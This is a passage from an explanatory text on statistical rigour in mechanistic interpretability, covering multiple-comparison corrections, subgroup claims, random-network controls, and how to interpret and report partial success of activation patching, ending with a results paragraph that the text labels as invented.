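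These false alarms can make it look as if the model uses different mechanisms for different inputs. A head with no effect has a 34% chance of passing in at least one of the eight groups, so about 48 of the 144 heads would seem to matter only for certain prompts. A head that matters equally in every group can also seem to matter only for some. If each group has enough prompts to detect the head's effect 80% of the time, the head will pass in all eight groups only 17% of the time.

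### Two corrections

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true effect is zero. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 1,152 tests, a p-value must be below 0.000043, so an average effect must be about 4.1 standard errors from zero instead of 2. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but many real effects also miss the threshold.

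Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a more lenient method in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass.

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Calculate a limit for each rank by multiplying 5% by the rank and dividing by the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit. That result passes, and so does every result with a smaller p-value.

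Here are ten invented p-values. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005 for all of them.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | pass | pass |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | pass | pass |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | fail | pass |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | fail | pass |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | fail | pass |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | fail | fail |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | fail | fail |
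| 8 | 0.35 | 0.040 | fail | fail |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.045 | fail | fail |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.050 | fail | fail |

Six results pass without a correction, five with Benjamini-Hochberg and two with Bonferroni. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the third result is slightly over its own limit but passes because the fifth is within its limit.

Some interpretability researchers already use these methods. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of flattery and lying, applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to tests of three interventions on six models, and 14 of the 18 results remained significant. The paper attributes two of the four nonsignificant results to a model whose baseline rate was already at its ceiling, so those two are weak evidence that the intervention has no effect.

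Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of what attention heads do, corrects within each family of tests and acknowledges that an earlier set of its results lacks a full correction. In the opening example, correcting separately within each group of prompts would keep the chance of a false alarm in each group at 5%, but the chance of at least one false alarm across all eight groups could still be 34%.

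A correction for multiple comparisons doesn't cover choices left out of the list of tests, such as checking results repeatedly as they accumulate or choosing the donor inputs. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested 42 components of a language model with four different pairings of prompts and donors. Between 15 and 23 components passed the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, depending on the pairing, but only 14 passed with all four. Most of those that passed with some pairings but not others were heads with tiny effects.

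### Aspirin and star signs

A well-known medical warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988) reported in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* that aspirin reduced deaths from vascular causes within five weeks from 11.8% to 9.4%. To show how misleading subgroups can be, the researchers then divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed to raise the odds of death by 9% for patients born under Gemini or Libra, while it lowered them by 28% for everyone else (p < 0.00001).

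A test for interaction doesn't get rid of this result. The two estimates have standard errors of 13 and 5 percentage points, so the difference of 37 points has a standard error of about 14. The p-value is about 0.008, which would be fairly convincing if someone had named these two signs in advance. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of 12, and the Bonferroni threshold for 66 tests is 0.00076.

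False subgroups can also exaggerate a benefit. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from the breast-cancer trial research group EBCTCG, includes an earlier trial of the heart drug atenolol. During the first two days, the drug seemed to reduce deaths by 71% among patients born under Leo, and none of the other 11 star signs showed a significant benefit. Over the first week, only Scorpio showed a significant benefit.

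The difference between star signs can be used to judge differences between more plausible subgroups. In ISIS-2, aspirin also seemed not to help diabetics or patients who had already had a heart attack. These differences were about as large as the one between star signs, and the ISIS-2 group didn't believe either of them. Interpretability researchers can make a similar comparison by repeatedly dividing their prompts into random groups and checking how often these groups differ as much as the real ones. Recording the largest difference across all 144 heads each time also corrects for the number of heads, even when their effects are correlated.

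### Rules for believing a subgroup

An early trial found that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women, and for years many doctors withheld it from women. Later studies didn't confirm the difference. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of questions, known as ICEMAN, to help readers judge claims of such differences. Its manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (2020), gives the criteria for the best rating on each of the five questions for trials. The last column below describes how well each criterion applies to groups of inputs.

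| Question | Best rating | For groups of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict which group would benefit more? | A protocol written beforehand names the direction | Carries over unchanged |
| Does earlier evidence agree? | A related trial found a significant difference in the same direction | Carries over, with other models or datasets in place of trials |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | A p-value of 0.005 or less | Carries over, but with enough prompts even trivial differences pass |
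| Did they test few traits? | Three or fewer, or a correction for the number | Less important, because new prompts are cheap |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | The analysis uses the trait's full range | Carries over, for example to prompt length |

Users combine the answers into a rating from very low to high credibility. Two clearly bad answers usually limit the rating to low, whatever the p-value. The star-sign result would get a good mark for its interaction test but fail on prediction and on the number of comparisons. Schandelmaier and colleagues admit that the thresholds are arbitrary and that the experts initially disagreed about them.

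They also doubt that anyone will ever have enough data to validate ICEMAN, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup claims. Neural networks differ most in this respect, because a researcher who finds that a head matters only for long prompts can generate a thousand new prompts and test that one claim without correcting for the search that produced it.

Medical advice on weak subgroup claims carries over poorly to neural networks. When a subgroup claim has very low credibility, ICEMAN recommends using the overall effect for every group. The ISIS-2 group defended this practice by arguing that a drug's effect may differ in size between kinds of patient but probably not in direction. That assumption is less justified for networks because anti-steerable inputs are common. If a claim about a group of inputs fails, measuring that group again is safer than assuming it behaves like the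 average.

### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its main example is a copy of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. The team fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated patterns of activity in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment with some success.

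A correction for multiple comparisons should remove those correlations, and the paper calls this the easy case. The harder cases are effects that are larger than chance but no larger than a random network would produce. Even random weights give different words different activations, so a probe can learn that some activations go with bad reviews. The probe's above-chance accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment.

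The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis again on B copies of the network with random weights:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The team used 100 copies in each of three experiments:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies.
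- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Locations in Pythia-160M.** Probes had to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained network's initial word vectors, which already accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. By the last layers, the trained network was clearly ahead.

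These tests measure what training added, so they don't show that the other layers of BERT lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the word vectors. Researchers can also randomise just one block of layers or use a partly trained network, but each comparison measures something different.

The same control also undermines scores for sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on randomised versions of those models. In many settings, the features from both got similar scores for how well an automatic system could explain them. The Alpaca researchers made a similar check for interventions by running their search on an untrained network.

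The salmon paper considers the deeper problem to be that several explanations may fit equally well, which random copies don't solve. In its example, components A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, as does one containing only B. Correcting for noise doesn't help, because the example has none. But a new intervention can distinguish the explanations. If researchers set A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the circuit with only B doesn't predict. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit with only A.

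### Decoys for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, so correlating them all with a behaviour makes false discoveries likely. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) addressed this with decoy variables called knockoffs. He tested the method on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative.

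1. From the 32,768 features at one layer, keep the 512 with the highest average activity.
2. For each feature, generate a decoy that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the label from all 1,024 features and decoys and gives each one a weight.
4. Subtract the size of each decoy's weight from the size of its feature's weight. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is as likely to lose to its decoy as to win.
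5. Keep the features that win by at least a margin t, where t is the smallest margin that satisfies

(1 + decoys that win by at least t) / (features that win by at least t) ≤ 0.10

The number of decoys that win by a given margin estimates how many useless features win by that margin. Here 129 of the 512 features survived, so at most 11 decoys can have won by as much.

A feature that fails the test may still carry a signal too weak to detect, so the result doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations. The 10% limit is an average over many repetitions of the procedure, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false. The limit also depends on how well the decoys imitate the features. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from normal distributions, whereas a sparse feature's activity is zero on many inputs. One of the ten top-ranked features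 was active on only 5% of inputs.

Even perfect decoys would test only association. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the surviving features may not be causally important, and Guo and colleagues make the same objection to this kind of error control in general. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a direction in Qwen-1.5B that predicted significantly better than chance whether the model would abandon its answer, but ablating it changed nothing. In another model, where the direction predicted capitulation better, ablation reduced capitulation by 4.8 percentage points. To test causation, researchers could ablate the 129 surviving features one at a time on new prompts and correct for 129 tests.

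### Almost no effect is exactly zero

The usual null hypothesis in tests of interventions is that a component's average effect is exactly zero, but in a trained network almost every component changes the output at least slightly. With enough inputs, any such effect becomes significant. Suppose ablating a head changes the logit difference by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the average is only 1 standard error from zero. With 170,000, it is 4.1 standard errors from zero and passes even the Bonferroni threshold for 1,152 tests. Since researchers can generate as many prompts as they like, whether the effect is significant depends on how many they choose to generate.

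*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found such an effect in Geneformer, a model trained on the activity of genes in single cells. Ablating 20 random heads lowered its score only from 0.704 to 0.697, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The p-value was below 10⁻⁸, so the drop would remain significant after any correction described here. Yet ablating 50 of the heads ranked as most relevant to gene regulation caused no significant drop.

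One alternative is to choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the true effect exceeds it. The following example uses three invented heads and sets that minimum at 0.10 logits.

| Head | Average effect | 95% interval | Different from zero? | Above the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.24 | yes | unclear |
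| C | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | yes | no |

More prompts would settle the question for B, but they wouldn't make C important. A researcher who tests many heads still needs wider intervals to allow for the number of comparisons.

Researchers choose the minimum by judgement, and their first choice may be unusable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) initially required a set of neurons to shift the output by half of the model's original margin. None of the 4,096 sets did, so the paper switched to a threshold based on the whole group's effect and disclosed the change.

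Components can also matter together even when each one's effect is below the minimum. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) counted a connection if removing it lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. Every connection met this threshold in circuits with eight or fewer connections, but none did in the largest circuit for the docstring task. A minimum for the average effect would similarly exclude a head that adds 2 logits on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the rest. Researchers who study heterogeneity should therefore apply the minimum within each group, or to the difference between groups.

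The other alternative is to compare a component with random ones, much as Shi and colleagues compared whole circuits with random circuits. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, did this for GPT-2 small on a task of repeating a four-word sequence. Huang first had to correct the ablation code, which had zeroed part of each layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. The faulty and corrected versions shared none of their top five heads.

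Huang then ranked all 144 heads on 100 sequences and tested the top five on another 100. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average for random sets of five heads was 0.029. None of 1,000 random sets matched the top five, nor did any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers.

This comparison avoids the assumption of zero effects, but it is easy to pass. The ranking of heads was almost identical on the two sets of sequences, with a rank correlation of 0.974. When a ranking is that stable, the top five will nearly always beat five random heads. Huang also ran a harder test of whether the top five matter more for copying than for other tasks, subtracting each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying and again comparing the top five with random sets. The average difference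 was 0.139, with a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run that Huang had committed to beforehand, it fell to 0.056, with a p-value of 0.274. The five heads clearly affect copying, but they may just be heads whose removal disrupts many tasks.

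## What a partial success supports, and how to report it

Huang's copying heads have a reliable effect, but their role is still uncertain. Interpretation is harder when an effect appears on only some inputs. Suppose researchers alter one component's output, and the network's answer changes as they predicted on 70 of 100 randomly chosen prompts. The true share of prompts where this happens is probably between 60% and 78%. Suppose also that the network never gives the predicted answer without the intervention, so chance matches don't inflate the score. At least five situations could produce this result.

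### Five explanations of a 70% result

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism operates on only 70% of inputs | Find a property that marks those inputs and use it to predict the effect on new ones | Large effects on the inputs it picks out and almost none on the rest, even at greater strength |
| The intervention pushes every input equally, but only 70% cross the threshold for a new answer | Measure logit differences and vary the strength | Similar effects everywhere, and more changed answers at greater strength |
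| Another component takes over on 30% of inputs | Repeat the ablation while holding the suspected backup at its usual output | The missing effect appears |
| The altered state carries a variable that is only correlated with the proposed one | Write inputs on which the two variables lead to different answers | The output follows the other variable |
| The altered state is one that the network never produces | Move the activation gradually towards its replacement | The effect appears only outside the natural range |

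Measuring logit differences is the easiest of these tests, since the researchers already have the data. Suppose the logit difference between the predicted answer and its rival is normally distributed across prompts before patching, with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. A patch that adds 3.5 to the difference on every prompt will produce the predicted answer on 69% of them. Adding 2.5 would produce it on 31%, and adding 4.5 on 93%. If the mechanism operated on only 70% of prompts, the share would stop rising at about 70%, however strong the patch. Very strong patches can put the network into unnatural states, so researchers should try weaker ones as well.

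The backup explanation applies mainly to ablations, where a later component can compensate for what the researchers removed. Holding that component at its usual output prevents this, but it can also block the route by which the ablated component normally acts. For example, holding the name movers fixed while ablating an S-inhibition head would hide most of what that head does. The test should also include prompts on which the ablation worked. If holding the suspected backup fixed increases the effect equally on all prompts, backup doesn't explain why 30% of them responded differently.

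Researchers can easily miss a correlated variable because the intervention does change the answer. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses a barometer as an example. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings storms. If somebody lowered the reading by lowering the air pressure, a storm might follow, but that wouldn't show that barometer readings cause storms. A fair test would choose readings at random and nail the needle in place. Woodward therefore requires that an intervention on a variable affect the outcome only through that variable.

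A patch that replaces a component's whole output can break this rule, because the output may carry several pieces of information. If a state that seems to store a person's name also stores the person's position in a list, either could have caused the new answer. To tell which, researchers need prompts where the name and the position lead to different answers, like those that Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed for entity binding.

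Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a component might operate only on short prompts, and a backup might take over on some of those prompts.

### Four kinds of claim

After these tests, researchers still have to decide how much to claim, because the same 70% success rate can be strong evidence for one claim and refute another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What refutes it |
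|---|---|---|
| The mechanism exists on some inputs | Clear effects on at least a few inputs, with artefacts ruled out | Another explanation for every success |
| It operates within a stated range | Success on new inputs from a range fixed in advance | Clear failures inside the range |
| It is typical | A random sample from a stated population | A confidence interval entirely below the claimed share |
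| It is universal | A proof or a test of every input | One clear counterexample |

The result refutes the claim that the effect occurs on every prompt, unless the failures come from the intervention rather than the network. It supports the claim that the effect is typical, if "typical" means more than half of prompts. It doesn't establish that the effect occurs on at least two thirds of prompts, because the interval's lower bound is 60%.

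A claim about what is typical depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a patch works on 95% of short prompts and 20% of long ones. Its success rate is 70% on a dataset with two short prompts for every long one, 57.5% with equal numbers, and 27.5% with nine long prompts for every short one, even though the network is the same. A claim limited to short prompts would hold equally well in each dataset, which is a good reason to prefer it if the researchers can identify the range of prompts it covers.

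The easiest claim to support is that a mechanism exists on some inputs. This is useful for showing that a network can do something at all, but it can't be used to predict what will happen on the next prompt. It is also hard to refute, because failures on other prompts don't count against it.

Researchers can also report how often an intervention works within a stated range, as in "On prompts with up to five names, the patch works at least 90% of the time." More data from that range, or a different kind of prompt within it, could prove this claim wrong.

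### Exceptions outside the range

Woodward argues that a relation can be explanatory even if it has exceptions, although philosophers have often held that scientific explanations rely on laws without them. He requires the relation to hold under at least some interventions on its variables. The range of changes over which it holds is its domain of invariance. For example, the ideal gas law fails at very high pressures, where forces between molecules become important, but it still explains how a gas behaves at ordinary pressures. On this account, a failed patch on a long prompt doesn't undermine a causal explanation of the network's behaviour on short ones.

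Woodward also separates this range from scope, the number of actual systems that a relation describes. An equation for the force in one kind of spring explains that spring's behaviour even if no other spring follows it. Similarly, a mechanism that operates on only 10% of prompts could fully explain the network's answers to those prompts. The success rate across a dataset is closer to a measure of scope. To test how well the explanation holds on a given prompt, researchers need to vary the intervention on that prompt, for example with different donors and strengths.

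Not every successful swap is evidence, though. For Woodward, an intervention tests a relation only if the relation predicts that the outcome will change. He considers the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes. Testing whether the pocket turns coins into dimes requires adding a coin that isn't already a dime, such as a penny. By this standard, swaps within the city buckets that Li and colleagues found don't test their explanation, because it predicts that none of those swaps will change the outcome.

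Woodward thinks that writing exceptions into a claim usually adds little. Physicists expect general relativity to break down at extremely small distances, but adding "except at extremely small distances" to the theory wouldn't improve its explanation of how the sun bends starlight. A theory that predicts what happens at those distances would be a real advance. In entity binding, the rule that a network looks up an item by its position works poorly for items in the middle of a list. Adding "except in the middle" to the rule only records the failure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues explained much of it by adding two other mechanisms to their model.

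Researchers can use an explanation before they know its exact limits. Physicists relied on Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism long before they knew where the equations fail. But if interpretability researchers decide where an explanation applies after seeing which inputs it fails on, they still have to test that boundary on new inputs.

### Components that need partners

A component may contribute to an answer only when other components do their part. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, analysed causes of this kind. In his example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit wasn't sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. It wasn't necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. Mackie's formula for the conditions under which the fire occurs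 is

(A and X) or Y

where A is the short circuit, X is everything else it needed, and Y is any other set of conditions that would have been enough. He called A an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

In a network, the formula's A could be a component's signal, X the signals it needs from other components, and Y another route to the same answer. If researchers restore A and the answer doesn't return, some part of X is missing. If they ablate A and the answer survives, some form of Y must be present. So when an intervention succeeds in 70% of cases, researchers should examine the other 30% for missing parts of X if they were denoising, or for alternative routes if they were ablating.

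Mackie also discusses a case that resembles a backup component. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they hadn't, the head of their organisation would have sent other members to do it. Smith and Jones still caused the crime. In the same way, a component can produce the answer in an ordinary run even if ablating it changes nothing. Mackie finds the case of two bullets that pass through a man's heart at the same moment less clear, and thinks ordinary language doesn't settle whether either one caused his death. If two components each supply enough signal at once, whether to call each a cause may be partly a matter of convention. Researchers can avoid the dispute by reporting the effect of ablating each one alone and both together.

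Mackie also uses the philosopher John Anderson's idea of a causal field, the set of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. If the question is what causes influenza in people, it doesn't matter that a proposed cause has no effect on rats. The field also limits what can count as a cause. Radiation may explain why a man has skin cancer now and didn't before, but it can't explain why he has it and other men with the same exposure don't. Similarly, if every prompt in a dataset contains a repeated name, the repetition can't explain why a patch works on only 70% of them. To study the role of the repetition, researchers need prompts without it.

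Mackie's account of causation can justify a causal claim based on partial success, perhaps too easily. He notes that people know sweets cause tooth decay without being able to list everything else that decay requires. A claim that a component matters under some unspecified conditions has the same form, and its supporters can blame any failure on a condition that nobody has identified. Researchers can make the claim testable by specifying the missing conditions, creating them on prompts where the patch failed, and checking whether the patch then works.

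### Whether a component belongs to the mechanism

An intervention can also succeed through a component that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a component belongs to a mechanism. According to the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a component belongs if it is part of the whole, intervening on it can change what the mechanism does, and intervening on what the mechanism does can change the component.

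The toy network that Makelov and colleagues built, which outputs whatever number it receives, shows why both directions matter.

| Hidden unit | Does it change when the task's input changes? | Does changing it affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, which the output ignores | yes | no |
| Unit 2, which is normally always zero | no | yes |
| Unit 3, which passes the number on | yes | yes |

Only unit 3 passes both tests. A probe would find the number in unit 1 as easily as in unit 3, and an intervention on unit 2 would change the output as predicted.

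In 2017, Baumgartner and Casini objected that nobody can strictly meet Craver's requirement. A component is part of the whole, so researchers can't manipulate the two independently, as an ideal intervention would require. The objection also applies to neural networks. Changing the prompt alters both a head's inputs and the network's behaviour, so it can't show that the behaviour acts on the head. The two-way test is still useful for screening components, even if it doesn't define what a mechanism is.

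It can also help to sort the failures (30% of prompts) by likely cause. If a component's activity doesn't change with the task on those prompts, the mechanism probably isn't engaged there. If its activity does change but ablating it has no effect, a backup component or a missing partner component is a more likely explanation.

### What to report

Researchers already collect data that can provide evidence for most of these explanations, but they rarely publish it. A report on an intervention with uneven effects should cover ten items.

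| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The output measure, the intervention, the source of any replacement values, and the set of inputs |
| Choice of inputs | How the researchers obtained the inputs, which ones they left out and why, and the result with those included |
| Average effect | The mean, with a confidence interval |
| Distribution | A histogram of per-input effects, in logits where possible |
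| Wrong sign | The share of inputs on which the effect was the opposite of the one intended |
| Low percentiles | The 5th and 1st percentiles of the effect |
| Groups | Which groups the researchers named in advance, which they found afterwards, and the difference between groups with its interval |
| Held-out results | The effect on inputs that played no part in choosing components, settings or groups |
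| Alternatives | Results with other output measures, replacement values and directions of patching |
| Comparisons | How many components, layers, strengths and groups the researchers tried, and any correction |

Estimating a low percentile takes more data than estimating an average. With 1,000 independent prompts, the estimate of the 5th percentile is roughly the 50th-lowest effect, and its 95% interval runs from about the 37th-lowest to the 64th-lowest. With 100 prompts, the estimate of the 1st percentile is roughly the single lowest effect.

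Prompts are often not independent, because researchers generate many of them from the same template. Kadu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to choose a unit of analysis that suits the design, such as the head, the prompt or the template. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates, with 25 prompts each, and the effects within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average is then larger by a factor of

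1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

so the 1,000 prompts are worth about 294 independent ones. An interval that ignores the templates would be only a little over half as wide as it should be.

When researchers report the share of effects with the wrong sign, they need a minimum size for the effects they count, because rounding errors can turn an effect of zero into a tiny negative number. Kadu and colleagues measured these errors by rerunning the same interventions in reverse order and in batches of a different size. Researchers can set the minimum clearly above the differences between such runs, or choose a larger minimum based on what size of effect matters in practice.

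The choice of output measure can change a conclusion even when the average is precise. Asiaee compared three measures on a simplified digit-recognition network. When each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, the confidence intervals for the three measures overlapped. At 50%, the simplified network scored 0.67 on how often its answers matched the original network's, but 0.58 on a measure based on KL divergence, and these two intervals didn't overlap. A researcher who tried only mild interventions would have concluded that the choice of measure didn't matter.

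### How other reporting rules differ

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare. Several groups have proposed rules to prevent such confusion, and they emphasise different problems.

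In a checklist about estimation, Asiaee asks researchers to declare their inputs, interventions and score, give a confidence sequence, disclose any adaptive sampling, and either correct for multiple comparisons or warn that the intervals are optimistic. A paper could follow all of this and still not mention that the effect reversed on a tenth of the prompts, because the checklist covers only an average, which may be clipped. Lan and colleagues come closer to requiring this information, since they recommend testing on random or complete sets of data and reporting negative cases.

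Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus more on what a score means. They want authors to state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, list the assumptions behind it in a numbered section, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a dormant route. A large effect can't support that assumption, because a dormant route could also produce one. The tests with other ablations and replacement values in the table above can challenge some of the assumptions, but the scheme doesn't replace a list of them.

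Lin and Liu support their case with an audit of ten papers, none of which had a section on these assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. An audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't have seen one in the main text. The coders also agreed on only 57% of the papers when classifying the disclosure of assumptions. The audits are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is, though the argument for stating assumptions doesn't depend on them.

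*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that if several explanations fit the data equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one. It also says that better statistics can't fix the mistake of measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. Reporting an average effect as evidence of a universal mechanism would be an example.

These proposals disagree about how binding the rules should be. Lin and Liu want major conferences to add theirs to their submission checklists. Lan and colleagues argue that guidelines should set only minimum requirements and remain open to revision, because passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is. Lin and Liu recognise this danger too, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate. A sensible compromise would be to require disclosure without treating it as a mark of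 quality. Readers may then see from ten honest answers that a result is weak.

They also exempt different kinds of work. The salmon paper exempts exploratory studies, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. This is reasonable for most of its requirements, but even researchers doing exploratory work can easily report how many components they tried. Lin and Liu exempt papers that avoid causal language. This is too generous, because reporting that ablating a head lowers a score is a causal claim, whatever the wording.

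Kadu and colleagues committed to an unusually strict rule for labelling their results, which required success on every criterion. Their preregistered replication met both criteria for a small interaction, but the comparison with control heads was unresolved, so they called the whole result exploratory. They also disclosed that two other preregistered hypotheses had failed.

Medical reporting rules are stricter about exclusions. CONSORT, the standard reporting guideline for randomised trials, asks researchers to account for dropouts and exclusions after randomisation, and to separate planned subgroup analyses from exploratory ones. Interpretability researchers could adopt both rules unchanged. For the first, they would report how many prompts they generated, how many they filtered out because the network got them wrong, and how many remained.

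Reporting rules for clinical trials are less helpful on reversals, because a trial report can't include a histogram of individual effects or the exact share of patients harmed. Interpretability researchers who copied trial reports too closely would leave out the equivalent results for a network, which are the most useful information it provides.

### A model results paragraph

The study below is invented, including the network, the head and every number. Researchers test whether head 7.3 of a language model carries the owner's name when a prompt lists who owns what and then asks who owns one of the objects. They patch the head's output from a clean prompt into a corrupted one that names a different owner.

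> **These results are invented.** Patching head 7.3 raised the logit difference by 1.9 on average (95% interval 1.7 to 2.1) across 1,000 new prompt pairs from 40 templates. The model gave the predicted answer on 70% of pairs (65% to 75%) with the patch and on none without it. Effects had a standard deviation of 1.6, a 5th percentile of −0.7 and a 1st percentile of −1.7, and 12% had the wrong sign. These figures include every pair. The success rate was 72% on the 940 pairs whose clean prompt the model answered correctly and 38% on the other 60. As the researchers predicted in their study plan, the effect was larger on lists of up to five items (2.7 logits, 600 pairs) than on longer lists (0.7 logits, 400 pairs), a difference of 2.0 (1.7 to 2.3). The success rate was 88% on short lists, with 2% of effects having the wrong sign, and 43% on longer lists, with 28% having the wrong sign. Both groups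 started from similar logit differences, so the gap in success rates isn't explained by a difference in how large an effect was needed to change the answer. Holding later heads fixed raised the effect on longer lists only to 0.9. On 200 further pairs with short lists, the owner's name and position predicted different answers, and the output followed the name on 172 (86%). Replacement values from 20 other prompts with the same owner gave average effects between 1.6 and 2.1. Ablating the head in clean runs lowered the logit difference by 0.8. The researchers had chosen head 7.3 from 144 heads using 400 separate pairs, on which its average effect was 2.4. After the main test, they noticed a weaker effect when the objects were animals, but on 400 more pairs the difference was only 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5). The results support the claim that head 7.3 usually carries the owner's name in lists of up to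 five items. They don't support that claim for longer lists or identify what the model relies on there.
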